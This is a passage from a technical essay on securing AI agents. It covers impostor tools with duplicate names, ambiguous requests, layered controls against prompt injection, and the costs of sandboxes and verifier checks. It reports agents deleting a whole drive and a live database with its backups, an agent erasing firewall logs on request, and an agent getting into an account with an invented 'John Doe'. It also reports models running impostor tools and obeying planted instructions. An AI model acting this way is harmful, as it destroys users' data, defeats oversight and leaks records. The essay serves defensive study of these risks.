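A cap on refunds limits the money lost to a wrong guess, but it doesn't stop the office assistant from guessing. An agent that fails closed on ambiguity stops when a tool name matches more than one tool or a user's request has more than one reading. ASI02's wording covers only the first case. Ordinary code can reliably detect a clash of names, but an unclear request is much harder to catch because the model has to detect that its interpretation may be wrong.

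### Two tools with one name

Suppose the office assistant uses two servers, one from the company's payment provider and one from a marketing firm, and both offer a tool named "refund". The current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allow this, since a name should be unique only within one server. They recommend that software combining several servers tell such tools apart, for example by putting a server identifier in front of each name, but a product can ignore this and still follow the protocol. The naming rules in the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), didn't mention clashes between servers.

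A harness that can't tell two tools with the same name apart has to pick one. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) tested several ways of picking, using a payment assistant with one bank-approved tool and one impostor of the same name. When the harness took the first tool in its list, the impostor ran in all 100 trials if it was listed first and in none if it was listed second. When the harness compared descriptions, the impostor ran in all 100 trials in which its description sounded more trustworthy. When the descriptions were identical and the harness chose at random, the impostor ran in 52 of 100 trials. These results follow almost directly from the selection rules, so the experiment mainly confirms that nothing in the protocol prevents them.

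In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, three of the same researchers (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) then let language models choose between tools. The user asked for a dataset, and the model could use the real tool or an impostor from another server. The table gives the results of 50 trials per model in which the impostor copied the real tool's name and description and accepted the same arguments.

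| Model | Ran the impostor | Asked the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 94% |

No model ran the real tool in any of the 250 trials. Choosing at random would have picked it about half the time, so the models probably chose based on something incidental, perhaps the order of the list. Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but that didn't help.

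Refusing whenever two names are identical would have stopped all of these calls, but it wouldn't stop every impostor. In another test, the impostor had an unrelated name but an official-sounding description, and DeepSeek V3 still chose it in 50% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, also lists names that use lookalike letters from other alphabets. The harness treats a lookalike and the original as different names, each with exactly one match, so it finds no ambiguity. By contrast, when the impostor shared a name but nothing else about it fitted the task, the wrong tool ran in at most 2% of trials.

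### Full names, pinned versions and an approved list

A stricter harness keeps a list of approved tools and runs nothing else:

1. When an administrator approves a tool, the harness records its full name, its server, its version and a digest, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes.
2. The harness shows the model only the tools on the list.
3. When the model requests a call, the harness looks up the full name and compares the version and digest.
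4. If exactly one entry matches, the call runs. Otherwise the harness refuses it and reports the problem.

*OpenAgenet* (2026) describes a design for a registry of agents and tools that records each tool's server, version and digest, so that nobody merges two tools just because their names match. For tools that an agent discovers while it works, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person approve each addition to the list.

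The server identifier in the full name has to come from the company's own configuration. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, notes that a malicious server can claim any provider's name, and the protocol itself warns against relying on the name a server reports. The harness also has to use the identifier when it runs the call. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that the coding tool Cursor added a server prefix to every tool name and then ignored it. Even if the model chose the tool from the second server, Cursor ran the one from the first. A later version may have fixed this, but a company can easily test for it in its own harness.

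As with tool descriptions, a pinned version stays in use until somebody approves another. Without pinning, a server can change between restarts, because a common launch command fetches the latest version every time. But with pinning, security fixes also have to wait for approval.

Public registries are a poor substitute for the company's own list. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025. They found 212 entries that an outsider could have taken over because the original owner had deleted their account, and another 304 because the owner had renamed their account.

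Prefixes also cause minor problems with name length. On Drupal's site, a developer proposes shortening tool names to leave room for the prefix that client software adds. The suggested workaround, renaming the server from "drupal-local" to "dl", makes the prefix less useful to a person reading it.

Refusing to guess causes little disruption here because a name clash is a configuration mistake. Once an administrator fixes it, the assistant doesn't have to stop for it again.

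### A deleted drive

A list of approved tools can't help with the manager's request about last week's delay, because there were two delays and no lookup can show which one the manager meant.

Misunderstandings like this can destroy data. *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), in The Register, describes what may be the best-documented case. The Register interviewed the user, a Greek photographer identified as Tassos M., who was using Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to build a program that would sort photos by rating. While clearing the project's cache, the agent deleted everything on the computer's D drive. The files bypassed the Recycle Bin and Tassos couldn't recover them, although most were backed up on another drive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) dates the deletion to 27 November 2025.

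Tassos had turned on a mode that lets the agent run commands without asking, and accepted part of the blame. Google said only that it was investigating. The explanation therefore comes mostly from the agent, which wrote that its command had targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, but this one is plausible.

If this is right, telling the agent to ask about unclear requests might not have helped, because it apparently thought it knew which folder to clear. A rule in the harness against deleting anything outside the project would have worked whether or not the agent had doubts.

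A 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, is closer to a case of true ambiguity. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was reportedly working on a task in the test environment, but its instructions did not confine it there. The agent deleted the live database and its backups.

### When a question is worth asking

A question takes up the user's time and delays the task, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has misread the request, *L* the loss if it has, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

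*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a question costs $5 and the chance of a misreading is 2%. A possible loss of $5,000 then has an expected cost of $100, so the assistant should ask. For a possible loss of $50 the expected cost is $1, and the assistant should go ahead. Dividing *c* by *L* gives the chance of error at which a question starts to pay:

| Possible loss | Expected loss at 2% | Ask at 2%? | Ask if the chance of error is above |
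| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $1 | No | 10% |
| $5,000 | $100 | Yes | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | Yes | 0.005% |

The weak point is the estimate of *p*. To apply the rule to a $100,000 loss, the assistant would have to distinguish a 1-in-10,000 chance of error from a 1-in-50,000 chance, and there is little reason to think a model can do that. Even much cruder judgments can be unstable. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models whether an agent should go ahead with various actions, putting each question in five equivalent formats. Across formats, the share of cases in which the model chose to act changed by only 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. An answer that depends that much on the question's format is a poor estimate of risk.

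KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots, decides when to ask for help by calibrating the model's confidence. The model proposes several next steps and scores each one. Researchers first run it on example tasks with known answers to find how low the right step's score can fall. The robot then keeps every step that scores above that threshold, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks for help. This guarantees a chosen success rate only if new tasks resemble the examples, which an office assistant that reads text from strangers can't count on.

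For large losses, it is simpler not to estimate *p*. The company can list the actions the agent must always ask about first, such as permanent deletion or a batch of refunds above a certain total, and have the harness enforce the list. Models also seem to handle such rules well. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, they followed it with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, averaged over cases that called for action and cases that didn't. The company then needs to estimate *p* only for the moderate losses that the list leaves out, where it can tolerate a mistake.

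### Do agents notice ambiguity?

ToolEmu (2023) was an early test of what agents do with incomplete instructions. It used a language model to simulate the tools, so researchers could look for risky actions without building every tool. Most newer tests run real or realistic tools and check what the agent changed.

Ji and colleagues tested how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project or rolling back a release. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action and the target, and in whether a mistake would affect shared or live systems. Five combinations of agent and model ran all 2,208 instructions with approval requests turned off. In the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. Most of the instructions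 were deliberately vague, so rates in everyday use should be lower.

Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-target actions, as expected. More worrying than the rate is that agents were almost as willing to act when the instruction made clear that a mistake would spread to live systems. The rule above requires agents to be less willing to act in those cases, since *L* is much larger.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested the effects of unclear goals, context and constraints separately. They took 48 tasks, made one of the three either vague or absent, and ran every version with five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

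Part of that 73-point drop is unavoidable, because the test held agents to rules that some versions never mentioned. Still, the drop suggests why asking often fails as a safeguard. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but one that doesn't know what it must not do can finish the job without noticing that anything is missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that the questions agents did ask could have rescued much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the violations. The company therefore has to supply the office assistant's prohibitions itself.

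In the same tests, the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, so a company can't assume that a model will be as cautious in its own product as it was in someone else's test.

### Judging an action and taking it

DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, the user asks the model to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, is reasonable, but deleting it permanently may not be.

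Three computer science students gave the reference answers. The models went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have gone ahead. The students all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so some of the models' apparent errors are differences in judgment.

Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models stopped to ask less often than when they were judging a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of the drop may be harmless, because a model that picks its own action can pick a milder one than the scenario proposed. But a company that tests an agent by asking "would you check with the user first?" will probably overestimate how often the agent checks when it acts.

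Other 2026 results vary widely between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models through 100 sessions each of workplace tasks that had missing information, and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then an agent may already have done the thing it should have asked about. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one such run, in which an agent carried out one irreversible action and held back two others. It also describes Claude Opus asking for a customer's account number when the order number was enough.

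Training can help an agent judge when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to ask when the answer is likely to be worth the trouble. The resulting agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, including clear instructions. But in software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because the answers add irrelevant material to the model's input.

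Developers' own figures mostly concern approvals. All three interruptions in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex actions followed a refusal by the automatic reviewer. The snapshot doesn't count questions the agent asked because a request was unclear, so it doesn't show how often the agent noticed it might have misunderstood.

### Users who approve without reading

An agent's question is useful only if the person answering thinks about it. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers usually approved even a clearly dangerous command. This is stronger evidence of carelessness than Anthropic's report, cited by Ji and colleagues, that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, because most of those requests were presumably harmless.

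This changes the sums. If *r* is the chance that the user's answer prevents the mistake, the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

In the $5,000 example, a question that always works prevents an expected loss of $100. With *r* at 13.6%, the testers' overall refusal rate, it prevents $13.60. At 5%, roughly their rate after 50 requests, it prevents $5, which is what the question costs. Frequent questions therefore make the important ones less valuable, which is a strong reason to ask less often about small things.

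How the agent phrases its question also matters. Users can easily answer "May I issue the refunds?" with a quick yes, but they have to pick a day to answer "Do you mean Tuesday's delay or Thursday's?" In Pochampally's tests, a plain "yes" settled simple requests for permission 97.5% of the time, but worked far less reliably when the agent had mixed a request for permission with a request for information. An agent that needs a fact should therefore ask for it separately from permission.

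A dry run, in which the tool reports what it would do without doing it, makes answering even easier. For the manager's request, the harness might show 40 refunds totalling $900 for Tuesday's delay and 310 totalling $8,000 for Thursday's. A manager who meant Tuesday would probably spot the larger number at once. In the Antigravity case, a dry run would have listed the contents of a whole drive. The harness should produce this preview from the actual call, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's misunderstanding. The protocol similarly recommends that client software show users a tool's inputs before running it and ask them to confirm sensitive operations.

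A company can also make actions reversible so that the assistant needs to ask less often. If refunds wait an hour before the money moves, and an employee can cancel them in that hour, a misreading might cost $50 in wasted work instead of $5,000. At a 2% chance of error, the question is no longer worth asking. Likewise, a delete tool that can only move files to the Trash would have saved the document that the file agent destroyed. The agent must not be able to remove the means of reversal, since a backup that it can delete, as at PocketOS, gives little protection. Somebody also has to notice the mistake in time to reverse it. Delaying an email gives people time to cancel it, but a customer list can't be recovered once it has left the company.

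### Ambiguity planted to stop the agent

If an agent stops when it is unsure, outsiders can stop it by creating ambiguity. In two of Anbiaee and colleagues' test set-ups, an impostor tool shared the real tool's name but expected different arguments. With one impostor, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user 22% and 24% of the time. With ten, it asked every time and never ran the wrong tool, but it also never finished the job on its own.

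Stopping unnecessarily usually does less harm than acting wrongly. A customer whose refund arrives a day late has lost less than a company that has sent its payment details to an impostor. Where delay is dangerous, as in emergency dispatch, *c* should include the harm from waiting.

The approved list removes most of the problem with tools, because a planted tool never reaches the model. The model's own caution is less reliable. When the number of planted tools that copied everything about the real one rose from one to ten, Claude Sonnet 5 went from asking 94% of the time to 80%, and from running the wrong tool 6% of the time to 16%.

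Unclear requests are harder to handle, because anyone can send the office assistant a confusing complaint. The harness can limit the damage by setting that complaint aside for an employee while the assistant continues with the others. Limiting how many questions the assistant can ask the employee about any one customer's complaints would keep a single person from filling the employee's queue. Once the limit is reached, the complaint should wait, because guessing at that point would reward whoever sent the confusing complaints.

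### Clear instructions from the wrong person

Planted text can be unambiguous. An instruction to send a customer's records to a particular address has one reading, and the email tool has one match in the approved list, so both checks pass. An attacker who knows that the assistant asks about vague requests has good reason to write precise instructions.

Asking about ambiguous instructions protects users from misunderstandings and can protect them from attackers who exploit a vague word such as "old", but it can't establish whether the person giving a clear instruction had the right to give it. If a company requires a preview of every email to a new recipient, an employee has a chance to notice a strange address. That requirement has to depend on the recipient and the data, because the assistant may have no doubt about what it is being told to do.

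## How do the controls fit together, and what do they cost?

Suppose an employee asks the office's AI assistant to handle a complaint about a lost parcel, and the complaint contains hidden instructions to email other customers' records to a stranger. A company with all the controls in place would have several chances to stop that email. Ordinary code would enforce most of the controls, and a few would depend on a model's judgment.

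*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the Kubernetes design, assumes that an attacker already decides every tool call the agent requests, and counts only controls that still work in that case. It therefore places them in the network, in a gateway that every tool call must pass through, and in the services behind the tools. The design is for agents that run computer infrastructure, but most of it would also suit agents in an office.

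### One lost parcel, from the tool list to the log

Before the task starts, the harness loads the assistant's tools from the company's approved list. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* recommends enforcing the list every time an agent requests a call, because agents can bypass a list that exists only as a document. It also warns that when an administrator adds a tool to Amazon's own gateway, any agent that can reach the gateway can use the tool unless a separate policy blocks it. Without that policy, the office assistant could use the payroll tool even if the company has an approved list.

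The harness then grants permission, for this job only, to read this customer's order, refund it and email the customer. Code enforces these limits, but somebody has to write them. Lost parcels are common, so an employee can write the permissions once and save them as a template. For an unusual request, a model might have to write them, and it could get them wrong.

When the assistant reads the complaint, the harness labels the text as untrusted. This takes only code and works whether or not the model detects the hidden instructions. The assistant then opens the tracking page through a proxy that allows the courier's site and little else.

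Suppose the model follows the malicious instructions and tries to email the other customers' records. The controls against this are all implemented in code. The database permission covers only one customer, so the assistant can't retrieve the other records. If that permission is too broad, the harness still takes the recipient's address from the order, and a data-flow rule still stops one customer's data from going to another person.

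The Kubernetes design deliberately overlaps its controls. In one example, an agent reads a planted instruction in a log to shut down a company's checkout service. The gateway rejects the resulting call because of the call's arguments. If the gateway is misconfigured and lets the call through, the server that controls the cluster still rejects it. The gateway has more information about the task, but the server is the control that the agent can't bypass.

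The refund is harder because it is part of the job. Code can confirm that the order exists, that the amount is no more than the customer paid and that the budget covers it, but not that the parcel is lost. A strict data-flow rule would block every refund that depends on the courier's page, so the company would probably exempt small refunds and have an employee approve the rest. A semantic firewall, which is a model, then compares the refund with the employee's request. It makes sense to run this check last because it costs the most, and that way it reads only the calls that the code has let through.

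The customer may have two parcels missing. Code can count the open orders and require a clarifying question whenever there is more than one, but the model has to handle subtler ambiguity.

For a large refund, the harness shows an employee the exact call. In the Kubernetes design, an approval applies only to that tool with those arguments, and it expires. An agent that gets approval for a $60 refund therefore can't use that approval for a $600 one.

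Code also writes the log, which links each request to the resulting tool calls and approvals. In the Kubernetes design, a burst of refused calls raises an alert because it often means an injection is under way. Microsoft recommends comparing the tool servers' logs with the agent's own activity to find odd sequences. In its example of the altered supplier tool, no single call would have looked wrong.

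If something goes wrong, an administrator needs a quick way to stop the agent. In the Kubernetes design, one rehearsed action revokes the agent's identity and ends its gateway sessions. Since the agent has no other route to its tools, it loses access to them even if its program keeps running. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes a similar switch in Copilot Studio, where an agent also can't add to its own tools unless somebody republishes it.

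### Which control helps with which harm

In the table, "prevents" means code stops the harm if someone has written the right rule. "Limits" means the control catches some cases or reduces the damage.

| Control | Leak to a stranger | Permanent deletion | Runaway cost | Wrong tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved tools and narrow permissions | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Prevents |
| Lists of hosts and recipients | Prevents | Nothing | Nothing | Limits |
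| Data-flow rules | Prevents | Limits | Nothing | Limits |
| Semantic firewall | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits |
| Tool budget | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Nothing |
| Approval with a preview | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits |
| Log and shut-off | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits |

The controls described as preventing a harm do so only under certain conditions. Narrow permissions prevent a deletion only if the agent's job doesn't include deleting things. An egress allow-list doesn't stop a leak through a service it permits.

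The semantic firewall and the approval are the only controls here that might catch a refund that satisfies every rule and is still wrong. That is a reason to keep them, even though neither is ever rated "prevents". The Kubernetes design lists such actions first among its remaining risks and leaves people to judge them.

### What national cyber agencies advise

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), is stricter than most company advice. It tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

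Read literally, this guidance would rule out the office assistant, which reads customer records and moves money. A company could follow the guidance more closely by having the assistant prepare refunds and emails for an employee to send.

Two of the document's invented scenarios are relevant to the order of the checks. In the first, a support agent checks its permissions when it starts and keeps relying on the result. An attacker who has compromised one of its components can use this to reach sensitive account functions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The harness should therefore check permissions at every call. The second illustrates why a log is much less useful if the agent can erase it. An insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to write to those files, so it deletes them.

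The UK's National Cyber Security Centre followed with interim guidance in August. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guidance calls for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that it also tells organizations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing any technical control, and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. The Kubernetes design starts from the same position.

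*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for the last step, stopping an agent and cleaning up afterwards. CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST set out the practices in October, and they range from preparing for an incident to reporting it.

### Have these controls been tested together?

Most sources that describe a full set of layers haven't tested it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* reports no attack success rates or overheads, and its ratings of which layer handles which threat are its author's own assessment. It does propose a good experiment in which testers attack each layer alone and then all of them together, and switch off the upper layers to check that the lower ones hold. Microsoft and AWS also give recommendations without test results, and both sell products that implement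 them.

Adding a control helps most when it misses different attacks from the other controls. If two controls each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both miss the same attacks, together they still miss 10%.

LlamaFirewall's published figures allow a rough test of this. PromptGuard alone cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, and AlignmentCheck alone cut it to 2.9%. If their misses were independent, both together should have left

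17.6% × (7.5 / 17.6) × (2.9 / 17.6) ≈ 1.2%

The measured rate was 1.7%, so the two guards overlapped somewhat but still worked better together. Those attacks were fixed in advance, though.

*APEX* (2026) did test a combination against attackers who adapted to it, although a narrow one. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the system turns the user's request into a contract, which lists the permitted actions and where each argument may come from. It then applies two checks just before any action takes effect:

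- One check traces the action back through the contract, and refuses it if an argument has no permitted source.
- The other check places unique markers in untrusted content, where no legitimate step would pick them up. If a marker turns up in a tool call, the agent must have used information that the task didn't call for.

No attack succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. No adaptive attacks succeeded through ordinary tools, Model Context Protocol servers or skills (packages of instructions and code that an agent can load). These results are excellent, but Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested, many of which had also reported attack success rates near zero, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing.

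APEX doesn't include an egress allow-list, a tool budget or human approval, so the result doesn't show how much those would add. It also excludes harm that the user's own request permits. If the user asks the agent to answer an email using the contents of the thread, and an attacker wrote the thread, the reply can be harmful without breaking the contract.

Other 2026 tests are narrower. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested adaptive attacks on a single defence against altered tool descriptions, and few or none succeeded, depending on the method. But it used GPT-4o-mini, an old model. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) compared results with and without labels that mark where a model's input came from, but didn't test permissions.

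The second of those studies also found a difference between harnesses running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One agent refused a test attack every time, while two others let it through 90% and 95% of the time. The experimenters chose that attack because the gap was so large, so it isn't typical. Still, it is another reason for a company to test the combination of model and harness it will run.

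### What a locked-down sandbox costs

There is better evidence on what restrictions cost. *Permission Denied* tested 12 coding agents, each a model paired with a harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Every agent tried each task three times under each of three policies:

- **Open:** the agent has administrator (root) rights, full network access and a writable file system.
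- **Non-root:** the agent loses its administrator rights.
- **Strictest:** the agent can also reach only 205 domains, can write only to a small part of the file system, and can't regain any privileges.

The experimenters didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, which showed up only as ordinary errors. Under the strictest policy, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows results for five of the 12 agents.

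| Agent | Success, open | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Rise in cost, open to strictest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |

Sol and Grok cost nearly the same under the open policy, at about $46 for all 89 tasks. Under the strictest policy, their success rates were still close, but Sol cost $59 and Grok cost $123. A company choosing between them using an ordinary leaderboard would not have seen this difference in cost.

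The strictest policy restricts the network, files and privileges together, so these losses can't be attributed to the allow-list alone. Most of the drop in success came with the loss of administrator rights. Averaged over all 12 agents, success fell by about 12 points under the non-root policy and by only 2 more under the strictest one. Four agents did slightly better under the strictest policy than under the non-root one, though with three trials per task that may be noise.

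The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. Six of them require the agent to change a protected part of the system. The seventh needs a file from a site that isn't on the allow-list, so the allow-list alone ruled it out. Agents still passed it 13 times by giving the right number without the file, perhaps from memory. On the 82 tasks that were still possible, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

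Agents rarely gave up when something was blocked. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while more runs ended in timeouts or wrong answers. Agents also spent money on workarounds, such as building a tool from source when they couldn't install it. On one task, GPT-5.6 Luna still succeeded 84% of the time, but its median cost nearly tripled. Some agents kept retrying sites they couldn't reach, and one run recorded 171 network refusals. A tool budget based on unrestricted runs could therefore be too tight under restrictions.

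Better error messages might reduce this waste. In the *Environment Steering* tests, agents completed more tasks when the harness explained which rule they had broken. *Permission Denied* gave its agents only a bare error and didn't test adding an explanation.

A company can also estimate in advance how much a new policy will lower an agent's success rate by checking whether the usual way of doing a job still works under it. Success hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%) on the 50 benchmark tasks where the standard solution still worked, but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on another 32 that required a different method. The office assistant doesn't install software or edit system files, so its success rate would probably fall less than these agents' did.

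The study measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how many attacks they stop. It also left out the time people save by having fewer actions to approve, which partly offsets those drawbacks. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. At ten seconds each, approving them by hand would have taken about 26 hours. That figure isn't a direct measure of the time saved, because nobody compared the same work with and without a sandbox.

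### What it costs to check every call

Checks by a model cost money on every call, even harmless ones. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of the 41 defences it surveyed need computing power beyond what the agent uses. *Permission Denied* cites a token overhead of 2.8 times for CaMeL.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of checking agents' actions in 2,970 simulated customer service conversations about airline bookings and shop orders. There was no attacker, but the agents had to follow rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. In the basic version, one model call chose each action. In the checked version, one call made a plan, another chose the action and a third compared the action with the rules. If the third call rejected the action, the agent received the reason and could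 try again.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed, basic → checked | Completed with no rule broken, basic → checked | Tokens, checked vs basic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

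The checked version used at least twice as many tokens and was hardly any safer. It used some of the extra tokens for planning, so checking alone would have used fewer.

Sah and colleagues report that the checker blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed tasks involved a violation. Either the checker approved many violations, or the audit also counted attempts the checker had blocked.

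The checker's instructions may explain part of this, because they required it to approve every search for a customer's identity, and the most common violation was using invented details. In one run of the basic version, a customer didn't want to share personal information, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with a made-up postcode and got into an account. A checker with those instructions would have approved the search.

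The checker also failed open, meaning that after three refusals in a row, the harness ran the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 conversations that had a checker, so it barely affected the results, but a company shouldn't copy this design.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the verifier tax the most consequential finding from any single study it covers, but rates the certainty as "Very Low" because nobody has independently repeated the experiment. According to the survey, a blocked agent looks for another way to the same goal, so checks should consider the whole plan instead of single actions. STAC's chains of harmless-looking calls support that advice. The verifier tax experiment supports it less well, since most of the blocked agents stalled or went in circles.

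Both models were small and completed less than 30% of the tasks even without a checker. Stronger agents often recover from a refusal, as they did in the Codex snapshot, so the near-zero rates of safe completion are probably out of date. The extra tokens are a more lasting problem, because even a stronger checker has to read each call.

Code could do part of this work for much less. Sah and colleagues suggest refusing any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result, which would target the most common violation without another model call. They haven't tested this, and the rule would also have to accept order numbers that customers supply.

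A company can also send fewer tool calls to the checker. For the lost parcel, the assistant makes about five model calls, one for each of its four tool calls and one for its final answer. Checking every tool call would add four model calls, or 80%. Checking only the refund and the email would add two, or 40%, and would still cover both calls that move money or send data out.
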